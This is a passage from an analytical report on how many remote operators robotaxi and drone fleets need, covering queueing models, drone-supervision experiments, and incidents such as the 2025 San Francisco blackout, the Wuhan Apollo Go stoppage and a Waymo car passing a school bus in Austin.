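Cruise's figures also suggest that a session lasts roughly 19 to 48 seconds. At an assumed 15 mph, a car would take 16 to 20 minutes to drive the four to five miles between sessions, and it would receive help for 2–4% of that time. The examples below use a car that runs alone for 970 seconds and then needs help for 30 seconds, or 3% of its time, which gives a fan-out of about 33.

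Fan-out is an upper limit that leaves the operator no free time. It can also vary for the same machine. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, so one person can supervise more robots without getting more done. More obstacles shorten the neglect time, so a robotaxi could have a higher fan-out in a quiet suburb than downtown. Adding robots lengthens the interaction time because the user has more to remember. An operator who distrusts the machines will also step in sooner than necessary.

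Goodrich later helped revise the idea as a co-author of *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a model it describes as more accurate than the usual ones based on neglect time.

The equation suits robotaxis better than drones because robotaxi operators respond to requests for help, while drone pilots must keep watch. If a pilot has to look at each drone for three seconds every minute, the pilot runs out of time at 20 drones, even if none of them has a problem. To supervise 100, the pilot needs either much shorter looks or a display that removes the need to check each drone individually.

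### Machines that wait for attention

Missy Cummings, who questioned Cruise's use of remote staff in 2023, had worked on this problem 15 years earlier at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argued that the original equation assumes a person who responds instantly. Real machines wait, and they added the waiting time to the equation:

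fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If our car waits an average of 30 seconds before getting its 30 seconds of help, its fan-out falls from 33 to 17, about the same as if its neglect time were halved.

Cummings and Mitchell distinguish between a machine waiting because the operator is busy with another one and a machine waiting because the operator has not noticed the problem. Researchers call the second cause a loss of situation awareness, meaning the operator no longer has a correct picture of what is happening and what will happen next. A machine also waits while the operator works out what to do, but the equation already includes that time in interaction time.

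A car waiting in a queue uses none of the operator's time, because the operator is busy elsewhere. Adding that wait to the equation therefore gives the number of cars an operator can keep moving at an acceptable standard, not the number that fit into an hour of the operator's time. A problem the operator hasn't noticed is a clearer loss, because the machine stands idle when the operator could be helping it.

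To measure these waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people supervise four simulated military drones for two half-hour sessions. Most participants were officers or trainee officers, and none had flown drones operationally. They had to keep the drones on schedule to attack a series of targets. The plan changed seven times in the easier session and 13 times in the harder one. Each person used one of four levels of automation, from a plain table of times to software that armed and fired the weapons unless the person stopped it within 30 seconds.

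Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Once Cummings and Mitchell included the waits, the predicted number of drones per person fell by 36% with the most automated system and by up to 67% with the others. In the harder session, an aid that highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes made matters worse, because participants became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected the drones.

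The experiment had only three people at each level of automation, so the exact percentages are weak evidence. It also used four drones throughout, so it tested the waiting times that go into the equation but not the fan-out that the equation calculates. It does show why an operator who should have free time by calculation can still leave a machine waiting. A robotaxi that sends an alert should cause fewer of these unnoticed waits, provided it detects that it needs help.

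### One agent with 20 cars, or 20 agents with 400

Fan-out describes one person, but most robotaxi agents work in pools. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) describes the centres where they work as essentially call centres for driverless cars. Call centres have a standard formula, Erlang C, for the chance that a caller has to wait.

The formula uses the number of agents on duty, c, and the offered load, a, which is the average number of agents who would be busy if every request were answered at once. With 20 cars that each need help 3% of the time, the offered load is 20 × 0.03 = 0.6. The calculation has three steps:

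- F = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)!
- B = (aᶜ/c!) × c/(c − a)
- chance that a request waits = B ÷ (F + B)

F is the relative weight of the situations in which at least one agent is free, and B is the relative weight of those in which every agent is busy. The exclamation mark means factorial, so 4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. The formula works only if a is smaller than c; otherwise requests arrive faster than agents can finish them and the queue grows without limit.

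With one agent, the share of requests that have to wait equals the offered load. If the agent is busy 60% of the time, 60% of requests arrive while the agent is busy and have to wait. With 20 agents and 400 cars, the offered load is 12 and each agent is still busy 60% of the time, but a request waits only if all 20 are busy at once, which is rare. The table uses 20 cars per agent throughout and assumes an average session of 30 seconds.

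| Agents in the pool | Cars | Offered load | Requests that wait | Average wait for those requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.6 | 60% | 75 seconds |
| 5 | 100 | 3 | 24% | 15 seconds |
| 10 | 200 | 6 | 10% | 8 seconds |
| 20 | 400 | 12 | 2.4% | 4 seconds |

A regulatory cap of 20 cars per agent would allow all four of these services, though passengers and other road users would have very different experiences with them. A small company can easily have longer waits than a large one, even with fewer cars per agent.

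The advantage of a large pool disappears quickly as the ratio rises. With 20 agents, 16% of requests would wait at 25 cars per agent, and 55% would wait at 30. Each agent would still have some free time at both ratios, because both are below the fan-out of 33. Going from 20 to 30 cars per agent would produce more than 20 times as many waits, so good performance at one ratio is a poor guide to how the next increase will perform.

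These results assume that requests arrive at random and independently, at a steady average rate, and that session lengths vary in a particular way, with many short sessions and a few long ones. They also assume that any free agent can take any request and that no request lapses. Waymo's requests do lapse, which shortens its queues, but Waymo also reserves some tasks for agents with the right certificate, which splits the pool and lengthens the queues. The formula also does not account for the fact that a waiting car sends no further requests. Allowing for this lowers the share that wait from 60% to about 55% for one agent with 20 cars, but hardly matters for 400 cars. Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, since one power cut can stop many cars at once.

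Cruise said that its agents answered more than 98% of sessions within three seconds, which allows a rough check against the example. There, a pool of 20 agents would answer about 99% of requests that quickly, while an agent working alone with 20 cars would answer only about 42%. Cruise's claim is plausible, then, if its agents were pooled. But if the cars needed help 4% of the time, the top of Vogt's range, the same 20 agents would be busy 80% of the time and would answer only about 83% of requests within three seconds. Cruise probably either kept its agents less busy than that as a rule or put more of them on duty when demand was high.

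Daw and colleagues built a more complicated model for a different kind of help. When a car predicts trouble, it sends its situation to the centre, where software simulates several ways the next moments could unfold and different people quickly choose a path for each. One car's request therefore creates a batch of tasks for many people at once. A batch can overwhelm a pool that handles single requests comfortably, so the average load is a poor guide to how many people the pool needs.

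They concluded that remote support was already much more efficient than putting a safety driver in every car. Cruise's ratio supports that, but their estimates of demand were far too low to staff the kind of service Cruise later ran. They based those estimates on California's records of disengagements, which are occasions when a test car stops driving itself, usually because a safety driver takes over. Cruise reported one per 5,205 miles, but in 2023 its cars opened a remote session every four to five miles, over 1,000 times as often. A safety driver doesn't need to take over when a car only requests confirmation that it may pass a parked lorry, but a remote agent may have to answer the request.

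### What Waymo's ratio implies about its cars

If each agent handles one session at a time, the average number of sessions in progress can't exceed the number of agents. Waymo had 70 agents for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, so sessions took up at most 70 ÷ 3,000, or about 2.3%, of the fleet's time. Solving the fan-out equation in reverse gives the same limit, since there were about 43 vehicles per agent and 1 ÷ 43 is about 2.3%.

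The 2.3% is an average over the whole fleet. Parked cars presumably needed very little help, so the agents could spend nearly all their time on the cars in service. If half the fleet was in service, those cars could have received help up to 4.7% of the time. The limit for cars on a journey was 4% to 6%.

Waymo's agents can't have been busy every second. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. If Waymo kept its agents below that level, sessions took up at most 1.6% of the fleet's total time, or about 3% to 4% of its driving time. With 70 agents sharing the work at that level, fewer than 1% of requests would have to wait, provided they arrived independently. Applying the same 70% limit to Cruise would lower its maximum from 25–50 cars per agent to about 18–35.

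These are all upper limits, and the true share may be far lower. Waymo might have kept 70 agents on duty for emergencies but needed only 20 on an ordinary afternoon. The limits also cover only the help that cars received, which could be less than they needed if agents fell behind and requests lapsed. If Waymo still had 70 agents on duty in November 2026, when it owned 4,488 cars, the limit for the whole fleet would have fallen to about 1.6%. That would be some evidence that its cars needed less help.

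### Experiments with one to 100 drones

The equations need testing with people, and most of those tests have used drones. The experiments that Cummings and Mitchell reviewed in 2008 found that one operator could control one to 12 aircraft, or one to eight ground vehicles, depending on the automation. Two later experiments varied the number of drones directly, and their results seem to contradict each other.

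*A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, by Monk, Rorie and colleagues, describes a NASA simulation in which 15 military drone pilots (16 according to the abstract) flew one, three and five large drones, modelled on the MQ-9 Reaper, through busy Californian airspace. The pilots sent each drone to circle over a series of targets for four or five minutes at a time, worked through checklists and talked to air traffic control. Software warned them when another aircraft was getting too close, but they had to choose and send the avoiding manoeuvre themselves. Each 40-minute run included six of these conflicts.

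The pilots kept a safe distance almost every time. They lost it in 0 of 86 conflicts when supervising one drone, 1 of 90 with three and 2 of 89 with five. One of the three failures came from a slow response; in the other two, the pilot turned the drone back to its course too soon. Three failures are too few to show whether the risk rose with the number of drones.

The rest of the work suffered more clearly. Pilots with one drone left it circling for an average of 16 seconds longer than necessary. That average rose to 76 seconds with three drones and 214 with five. Pilots with more drones completed more tasks in total, from 2.9 with one to 9.3 with three and 12.7 with five. Tasks per drone rose slightly, from 2.9 to 3.1, and then fell to 2.5. Olsen and Goodrich predicted this pattern, in which each extra machine adds less until the person is saturated. The pilots said they could comfortably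 manage about three drones.

The two sets of results differed because of the alarm. An approaching aircraft set off a sound and a coloured warning, and pilots responded to a single conflict about as fast with five drones as with one. No alarm sounded when a drone had circled long enough or could safely return to course, so pilots had to remember, and they were late when they had several drones. Alarms helped less when two went off together. Pilots took about 17 seconds to respond for the drone they were already watching and about 30 for the other. Some did not notice the second conflict until it became urgent enough to set off another alarm.

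The second experiment used far more drones. Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) tested pilots on Wing's delivery simulator for *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, a collaboration between Oregon State University and Wing. Each pilot worked two one-hour trials, the first with about 25 to 30 drones in flight and the second with about 80 to 100, over a 37-by-20-mile area around Dallas and Fort Worth. During each trial, one crewed aircraft approached, then two more, and finally the weather turned bad and the pilot was expected to pause operations.

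Adams and colleagues estimated pilots' workload from heart rate, breathing, eye movements, voice and muscle activity, on a scale where 60 or more meant overload. They also interrupted the pilots to ask about nearby aircraft and what the pilots expected to happen next. Workload generally stayed in the normal range and did not differ significantly between the smaller and larger numbers of drones. The pilots' awareness was good to very good throughout. The researchers wrote that the results "debunk the traditional theory" that more drones make pilots perform worse.

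The eye-tracking data for the larger number of drones came from only six pilots, so a moderate difference in workload could easily have gone undetected. Every pilot also did the harder trial second, after an hour of practice, which could have hidden some of the extra effort. The researchers designed the encounters with crewed aircraft so that pilots should not have to pause operations. The trials are therefore good evidence about routine supervision but much weaker evidence about handling several drones in trouble at once. Wing has an obvious interest in the result, though it also had the only pilots who did this job every day.

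The two experiments (three drones and 100) conflict less than they appear to, because the pilots had different tasks. The NASA pilots had to direct each drone, time its stay and send it on, so every extra drone added work. Wing's drones choose their own actions for most events, and its pilots spent most of their time watching a display of other aircraft. A pilot watching the sky over Dallas has roughly the same task with 30 drones as with 100. Neglect time and interaction time per drone are poor measures of this work because the pilot monitors the whole area. Better measures of the pilot's workload would be the number of crewed aircraft passing through, the size of the area and the number of decisions the drones can't make themselves.

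The trials also show that the count can vary depending on which drones are included. In the larger trial, the simulator was set to 200 drones per pilot, the launch sites held 446 drones, and the researchers expected 80 to 100 to be in the air. A year later, the FAA approved a maximum of 100 for Wing, which matches the top of that expected range, but Wing's certificate does not cite the experiment.

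Adams presented the results in July 2025 to the m:N Working Group, whose government, industry and academic specialists meet to work out how several operators can share many aircraft. Her work was part of ASSURE, the FAA's university research programme on drones, according to the group's *Meeting Summary* (2025). Drawing on three kinds of operation, she told the group that workload and performance changed with the need to communicate rather than the number of drones. Pilots in the Wing trials did not talk to launch-site staff, which they would do at work, so the comfortable workload at 100 drones may not carry over to days with frequent calls.

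A leader of the group told DRONELIFE (2026) that the number of drones one person can manage depends on the air traffic, the size of the area and the person's role. The group has since assigned some members to work on simulation tools for testing safety before the FAA certifies an operation. Another ASSURE project, *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements for Multi-UAS Components*, reviews published studies to inform FAA rules on one pilot flying several drones.

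*FleetScape* (2026) uses a harder test, giving pilots a problem at an awkward moment. Experienced drone pilots inspect simulated buildings with 5, 10 and 15 drones. The researchers pause the simulation to ask what the pilots know about their fleet, once in normal flight, once during a satellite positioning error and once when such an error occurs as drones come in to land.

### When one machine needs a person to itself

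An operator whose average workload is 60% still can't help the other machines when one suddenly needs their full attention. A driverless car may need a long session after a collision, and a drone with a failing motor may need someone to find it a landing site. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of one remote operator handling parallel requests from several automated vehicles at roadworks, repeats a question from earlier research about how many extra operators the remaining vehicles require when one of a person's N vehicles needs a takeover. The answer could be anything up to N − 1. The researchers also gave their operator a second screen showing another vehicle's front camera, so that one request did not hide everything else.

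NASA's Langley Research Center has drawn up a procedure in which a drone operator hands an "unhealthy" aircraft to a colleague, who supervises only that one, while the first operator keeps the healthy aircraft. Suppose three operators supervise 20 drones each and one drone fails. If nobody is spare, the colleague who takes the failing drone must first hand 20 healthy ones to the other two operators, who end up with 29 or 30 each. If a fourth operator is on standby, nobody's workload rises. Adding the standby operator lowers the ratio from 20 drones per person on duty to 15, and much of the safety of this arrangement comes from that operator, who normally has nothing to do.

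A handover takes time because the new operator must first understand the situation. Cummings and Mitchell recognised this delay but could not measure it separately, because their software recorded when a participant selected a drone, not when the participant had understood what was wrong with it. Operators also need this time whenever they move from one machine to another, so short sessions may be more demanding than their length suggests. An agent who answers 60 half-minute requests in an hour spends only 30 minutes in sessions but has to make sense of 60 different streets.

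Displays can reduce some of this effort. *HAT m:N Cognitive Task Analysis (CTA)* describes one that NASA developed for operators responsible for 100 small drones. The display shows the drones and their routes on a map, beside lists of alerts and the most recently viewed drones. *A Remote, Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Multiple-Drone Delivery Operation* describes a NASA simulation of a delivery service that tested whether automation keeps the workload manageable when several operators share the fleet.

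### Bored and tired operators

All of these formulas wrongly assume that an idle operator is perfectly ready for the next request. Cummings and Mitchell note that situation awareness can fall when workload is high, because tasks compete for attention, and when it is low, because people get bored and trust the machine too much. They estimate that an operator takes anywhere from seconds to minutes to notice a problem. So an operator who is busy 10% of the time may respond more slowly than one who is busy 50% of the time, although Erlang C would predict the reverse.

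According to the m:N Working Group, pilots in the Wing trials had their lowest overall workload while two crewed aircraft were nearby, but they were also less aware of the situation. The low workload score might mean that the task was easy, or that pilots had missed part of it.

Boredom should matter more for a drone pilot, who has to notice trouble, than for a robotaxi agent, who waits for an alert. The NASA pilots' prompt responses to alarms support this. But an agent who has sat through 20 quiet minutes still has to understand an unfamiliar junction within seconds. Cutting staff to keep everyone busy removes the spare capacity needed for a sudden rush of requests. One solution is to give agents other work between requests, provided that they can drop it immediately.

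Fatigue changes the calculation more directly. The experimental runs lasted between half an hour and an hour, but Waymo's agents work shifts of about nine hours, and the proposed Part 108 would allow 14-hour days. If the agents in our pool of 20 take 40 seconds per session instead of 30 by the end of a shift, and each still covers 20 cars, the offered load rises from 12 to 16 and the share of requests that wait rises from 2.4% to 26%. A company that set its ratio by timing fresh agents would then have too few agents late in the shift.

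## What happens when many machines need help at once?

The waiting times calculated so far assume that cars need help independently of one another. But during a power cut, a flood or a data link failure, many machines need help at the same time for the same reason, which is called correlated demand. Staffing that works well on an ordinary day may then be far too low.

In the example of 400 cars and 20 agents, an average of 12 cars need an agent at any moment. If their problems are unrelated, that number reaches 24 only about 0.1% of the time. But if a blackout turns off the traffic signals across a district, every car there has the same problem. The average rises, and the spare agents meant to cover chance variation are soon busy.

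### How quickly a queue builds

Suppose a storm doubles the share of time each car needs help, from 3% to 6%. The average number of agents needed rises from 12 to 24, but only 20 are on duty. At 30 seconds per session, they can finish 40 requests a minute while 48 arrive, so the queue grows by eight cars a minute. Under the formula used earlier, it would grow without limit.

In practice the queue would level off, because a waiting car sends no further requests. With a fleet of 400, it would settle at about 67 cars, each waiting around 100 seconds. The company is short of only four agents, yet nearly every request would have to wait, compared with 2.4% before the storm. The calculation also leaves out traffic. If waiting cars block a junction, other robotaxis get stuck behind them and may request help too.

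In the extreme case, every car calls for help at once. Each agent works through an equal share of the fleet, so the last car waits roughly the length of a session multiplied by the number of vehicles per agent.

| Vehicles per agent | Last car's wait, 30-second sessions | Last car's wait, two-minute sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 43 (Waymo, February 2026) | 21.5 minutes | 86 minutes |
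| 64 (Waymo, November 2026, if it added no agents) | 32 minutes | 128 minutes |

The two Waymo rows overstate the problem somewhat because they count the whole fleet, including parked cars, which would not call for help. Pooling agents doesn't shorten these waits, because a larger pool is faster only when some of its agents are free. One agent with 20 cars and 20 agents with 400 cars both take ten minutes.

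To finish every session within a minute, a company would need one agent for every two cars. No company could afford that many agents on ordinary days, so companies have to prevent some requests or, as Zoox does, reduce the number of cars in service.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) said that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. The cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes a car asks a remote agent to confirm that it may cross and waits at the junction until it gets an answer.

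This worked for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, around sunset, requests rose well above normal and answers began to take longer. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a Waymo blog post published three days after the power cut, said the company's cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests had created a backlog and added to congestion.

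*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed for itself and the city's emergency services, uses city records to describe the effects on the street. The agency found 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle lost 41 minutes. A disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and firefighters at the substation had to move a third. The agency believes its records miss many incidents because staff were too busy to write them down.

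The city also had trouble reaching the company. Dispatchers called Waymo's emergency services hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One employee was on the line for 53 minutes. At 5:46 pm the mayor texted Waymo's co-chief executive about the blocked fire engine, according to Mass Transit (2026). In June 2025, five calls to the hotline, lasting 38 minutes in total, had also failed to get an effective response. So Waymo had at least two overloaded queues that evening, one of cars needing help and one of people calling about them.

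Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. Some cars stopped more than once, so this is not the number of cars, although SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. In more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and in at least 63, staff or firefighters had to retrieve it. Waymo said the total includes stops caused by ordinary congestion, so the total can't be used to count the cars that were waiting for an agent. The company declined to say how long the cars had obstructed traffic.

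### Was a shortage of agents the cause?

A shortage of agents doesn't fully explain these delays. Waymo said at a March 2026 hearing that its remote assistance team had about 70 people, the same number it had already published for staff on duty, The Voice of San Francisco reported. At 30 seconds per session, 70 free agents could have answered one call from each of the 829 cars in about six minutes, even if all the cars had called at once. If all 7,000 crossings had needed a confirmation, the work would have taken 58 agent-hours, or about five agents working for the 11 hours from noon.

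The agents also had to help cars in other cities, and the requests arrived unevenly. But a 40-minute delay suggests there was another problem too.

One likely reason is that after a car crossed one dark junction, it drove to the next and might request help again. If a car in the blackout drove for two minutes between requests and then needed 30 seconds of help, one agent could look after at most five such cars, compared with 33 in the ordinary example. Each session may also have taken longer than usual, because the agent had to judge a crowded junction with no working signals.

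Connection failures can also delay or prevent help, even when agents are free. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut had knocked out mobile networks too, and a Waymo spokesperson quoted by LightSource said the outage's effect on local connectivity had delayed some confirmations.

Some robotaxis were also blocking others, and a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that clearing them might require moving particular cars first. An agent who handles one car at a time could approve a path that another stationary Waymo is blocking. A quarter of the city's 42 incidents mentioned more than one driverless car, so this can't have been very rare.

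More agents would still have helped with the confirmations, particularly in the first minutes after 5 pm, before a short queue became a traffic jam. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), former NHTSA adviser Missy Cummings called for regulation to ensure backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. At the hearing, a city supervisor said Waymo needed a workforce that could expand in an emergency and questioned its reliance on agents in the Philippines. However, distant agents have an advantage in this kind of emergency, because a power cut in San Francisco doesn't cut power to their control room.

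Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon, told Fortune (2025) that the disruption looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The timeline partly supports him, since nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of service. City reports peaked even later, between 6 and 8 pm. But Waymo's policy was to let passengers finish their trips, and empty cars still had to park or return to a depot through streets where the traffic signals were out. Some of Waymo's own facilities had also lost power.

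### What Waymo changed

Waymo told the Commission in January 2026 that it had added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so it can act sooner. It can also now mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there the reason for the dark signals and reduces their requests for confirmation. For the hotline, the company described more training for dispatchers and a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

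Marking the blackout is probably more effective than hiring, since it prevents requests and works equally well for 100 cars or 1,000. But Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution, and cars that cross dark junctions with fewer confirmations depend more on their software being right. Waymo's filing gives no figures for how often an agent had told a car not to cross, which would show how much protection the checks gave.

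The fix also applies only to power cuts. Trock (2026) reported in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that, over the Fourth of July holiday in 2026, idling Waymo cars ran out of battery in gridlocked traffic and blocked streets for hours. Remote agents could have done little once the batteries were empty.

On 18 November 2026, Waymo watched a storm approach San Francisco for hours and reduced its fleet in advance, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). At least five cars still got stuck on flooded streets, and Waymo suspended the service just after 11 am. One passenger said remote staff got her car into the right-hand lane only after half an hour of failed attempts. With only five cars reported stuck, a queue for agents seems an unlikely explanation, and the harder problem was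 finding a safe way through the water.

Five days later, Waymo stopped its Bay Area service at 4 am, before the next storm arrived (Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026)). Stopping service almost completely prevents a surge in requests for help, but it leaves passengers without a service and only works for dangers that a company can forecast. An earthquake would come without warning, and could cut power, damage roads and overload the mobile network at the same time.

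### When cars lose their connection

Cruise had a different kind of mass stoppage in June 2022, when nearly 60 of its cars stopped around San Francisco over 90 minutes one night after losing contact with a company server, Wired reported that July. About ten more stalled in the North Beach district in August 2023, and Cruise blamed a music festival for overloading the mobile network. It is unclear how long such stops usually lasted. The City and County of San Francisco's presentation *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (August 2023) said Cruise did not disclose the duration of its cars' unexpected stops, and that city records showed incidents lasting from minutes to hours.

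Extra remote operators cannot help while the connection is down, because nobody can send the cars advice. The company needs a second network, staff who can reach the cars in person, or software that can drive to a safe parking place without a connection.

The largest reported stoppage of this general kind took place in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026, when cars from Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, halted on main roads and elevated highways. Police began receiving calls at about 8:57 pm, according to Zhang's *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (2026). A traffic officer put the number of stalled cars at 100 or more in a video cited by The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*.

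The 100 stopped cars could be about a quarter of Baidu's Wuhan fleet or less than a tenth, because reports of the fleet's size differ. Sing Tao Headline's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026) reports that Baidu has about 400 cars in the city, while Singh, in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, reports more than 1,000.

Police blamed a "system failure" and reported no injuries, though videos showed other vehicles running into the back of some of the cars. A passenger interviewed for *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) said his 20-minute journey had taken nearly two hours. His calls to customer service went unanswered, and he stayed in the car because traffic was passing close to the doors.

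Accounts of the cause conflict. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought the cars had probably lost contact with Baidu's central system. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, citing Nikkei Asia and Reuters, later reported a preliminary finding that Baidu's engineers had ordered moving cars to stop in order to collect data. The second account is more specific and reportedly comes from the official inquiry, but it is second-hand. Baidu had not published the cause by early September, when the service was running again in some outer districts, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

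If the connection failed, more remote operators could not have moved the cars. If engineers sent a stop command, the quickest remedy was to cancel it for every car at once, which would take one authorised person rather than a hundred operators. In either case, more people answering calls would have helped passengers decide whether to get out. They might have done more, because the passenger in Wang's account said his car finally left the main carriageway after the in-car emergency call system responded, so at least that car could apparently still move.

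Zhu also said the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. According to 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a draft Chinese standard completed in June would similarly require the automated system to handle the situation reasonably on its own when communication or remote assistance fails.

### Why drones can't wait in a queue

A drone's battery limits how long it can wait for a command. Suppose one pilot has 100 delivery drones in the air, each with five minutes of battery beyond what it needs to get home. A thunderstorm approaches and they all have to turn back. If the pilot must command each drone separately, and each command takes ten seconds, only 30 drones get one within five minutes. The other 70 may no longer have enough power to return. With 20 drones, the pilot would finish in under three and a half minutes.

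A large fleet needs a single command that recalls every drone, or software that recalls them automatically. In the Wing trials, for example, the right response to bad weather was to pause operations. If one action can pause the whole fleet, the number of drones per pilot matters much less during the pause.

Weather also shortens the time available. A drone five miles from its base that flies at 60 mph can return in five minutes in still air. A 20 mph headwind raises that to seven and a half minutes, and it slows the other drones on the same side of the base at the same time. Landing space can run out too. If 100 drones return to a site with 20 pads and each pad takes one landing a minute, the last drones land about four minutes after the first. Spare landing areas would shorten that wait, though adding a pilot would not.

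A pilot can't send commands to a drone that has lost its data link, so the emergency procedure has to be on the drone before take-off. Wing's drones, for example, fly a set route to regain contact. This kind of procedure needs no attention from the pilot, but a network failure could start it on all 100 drones at once. Routes that are safe for one returning drone might cross when the whole fleet uses them, so the company has to plan them together. A degraded satellite positioning signal can also affect every drone in an area, and Zipline's waiver requires it to stop flying in that case.

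Closed airspace needs more human judgement. If a medical helicopter has to land in the middle of a delivery area, drones inside the closed zone must leave or land, and drones outside must stay out. The route home for some may cross the zone, and a single recall command could send them through it. Software can plan detours if it has the zone's boundary and the drones have enough battery. Drones that can't detour need somewhere else to land, and if there are several, the pilot may have only a minute or two to choose a place for each.

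## Does help from a remote operator prevent harm?

A remote operator can prevent harm only if the machine detects that it needs help and requests it, the operator gives the right answer, and the machine acts on that answer in time. The operator ratio mainly affects how long the machine waits for an answer. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus, sent a remote agent a question about it, and drove past the bus after the agent answered wrongly. Having more agents on duty would probably not have prevented the mistake.

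### The school bus in Austin

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is still looking into the case. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the preliminary findings. At about 7:55 am on 12 January, in clear, dry weather, a bus had stopped to pick up pupils on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through lanes each way. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were extended. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped.

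The empty Waymo car came from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance a question, "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth car went by before the answer came. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind followed, and there was no crash.

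The car's software had detected its own uncertainty, and the car stopped in a safe place and sent the agent a sensible question. The agent's answer then led the car to pass the bus, and a faster answer would only have led it to do so sooner. Without an answer, the car might have stayed put until the bus left, although its software might also have reached the wrong conclusion without help.

The NTSB has not determined why the agent said "No". The question covered both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, so the one-word answer doesn't show which the agent got wrong. If the agent saw a still image, the flashing lights could have been dark at that instant, though the stop arms should have been visible. The agent may also have seen other drivers passing and assumed the bus was not loading. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the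 final report to take 12 to 24 months.

Waymo's cars had trouble with school buses before this. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a media report that a Waymo car had failed to stay stopped for a bus in Atlanta (NHTSA, 2025). Waymo found a software problem that contributed to cars slowing or stopping for a bus and then driving on. It updated the software on 17 November and said its cars now performed better than human drivers in such situations (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). Waymo formally recalled 3,067 vehicles in December.

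The violations continued, however. On 14 January a Waymo car passed a bus on a special-needs route, and the NTSB later added an incident from 25 March to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026). In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after the update. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the probe covers 2,895 vehicles and quotes Waymo as saying it had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging but limited evidence, because schools close for much of the summer and police can cite only the violations they learn about.

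NHTSA also wants to identify what caused the later incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026). Its findings could show how often remote agents were involved. A bus camera can record a car stopping, waiting and driving on, but not whether the software or a person made the mistake.

### Can a car reject bad advice?

All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. According to their letters to him, Waymo's system is designed to refuse unsafe paths, May Mobility's must validate every suggestion, and Nuro's can override a remote assistant's input. Waymo says it tests its safeguard before every software release. Markey's office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on the companies' claim.

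These checks are most convincing when the car can detect the danger. In Motional's example, the system won't carry out an approved plan if it finds an object in the way. If an agent suggests a path that would hit a cyclist, the car's sensors detect the cyclist, and their readings are a good basis for rejecting the path.

In Austin, the agent supplied a fact that the car couldn't determine itself, so the car had little to check the answer against. The lane ahead may also have been clear. The law makes drivers wait because a child might step out from behind the bus, and a sensor can't detect a child who is still hidden.

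The car might well have braked if a child had run into the road, so the companies' claim could be true of advice that would lead to an immediate collision. But it is false as a general claim about unsafe advice. One incident is enough to show that, but not to show how often agents make such mistakes or how often cars catch them.

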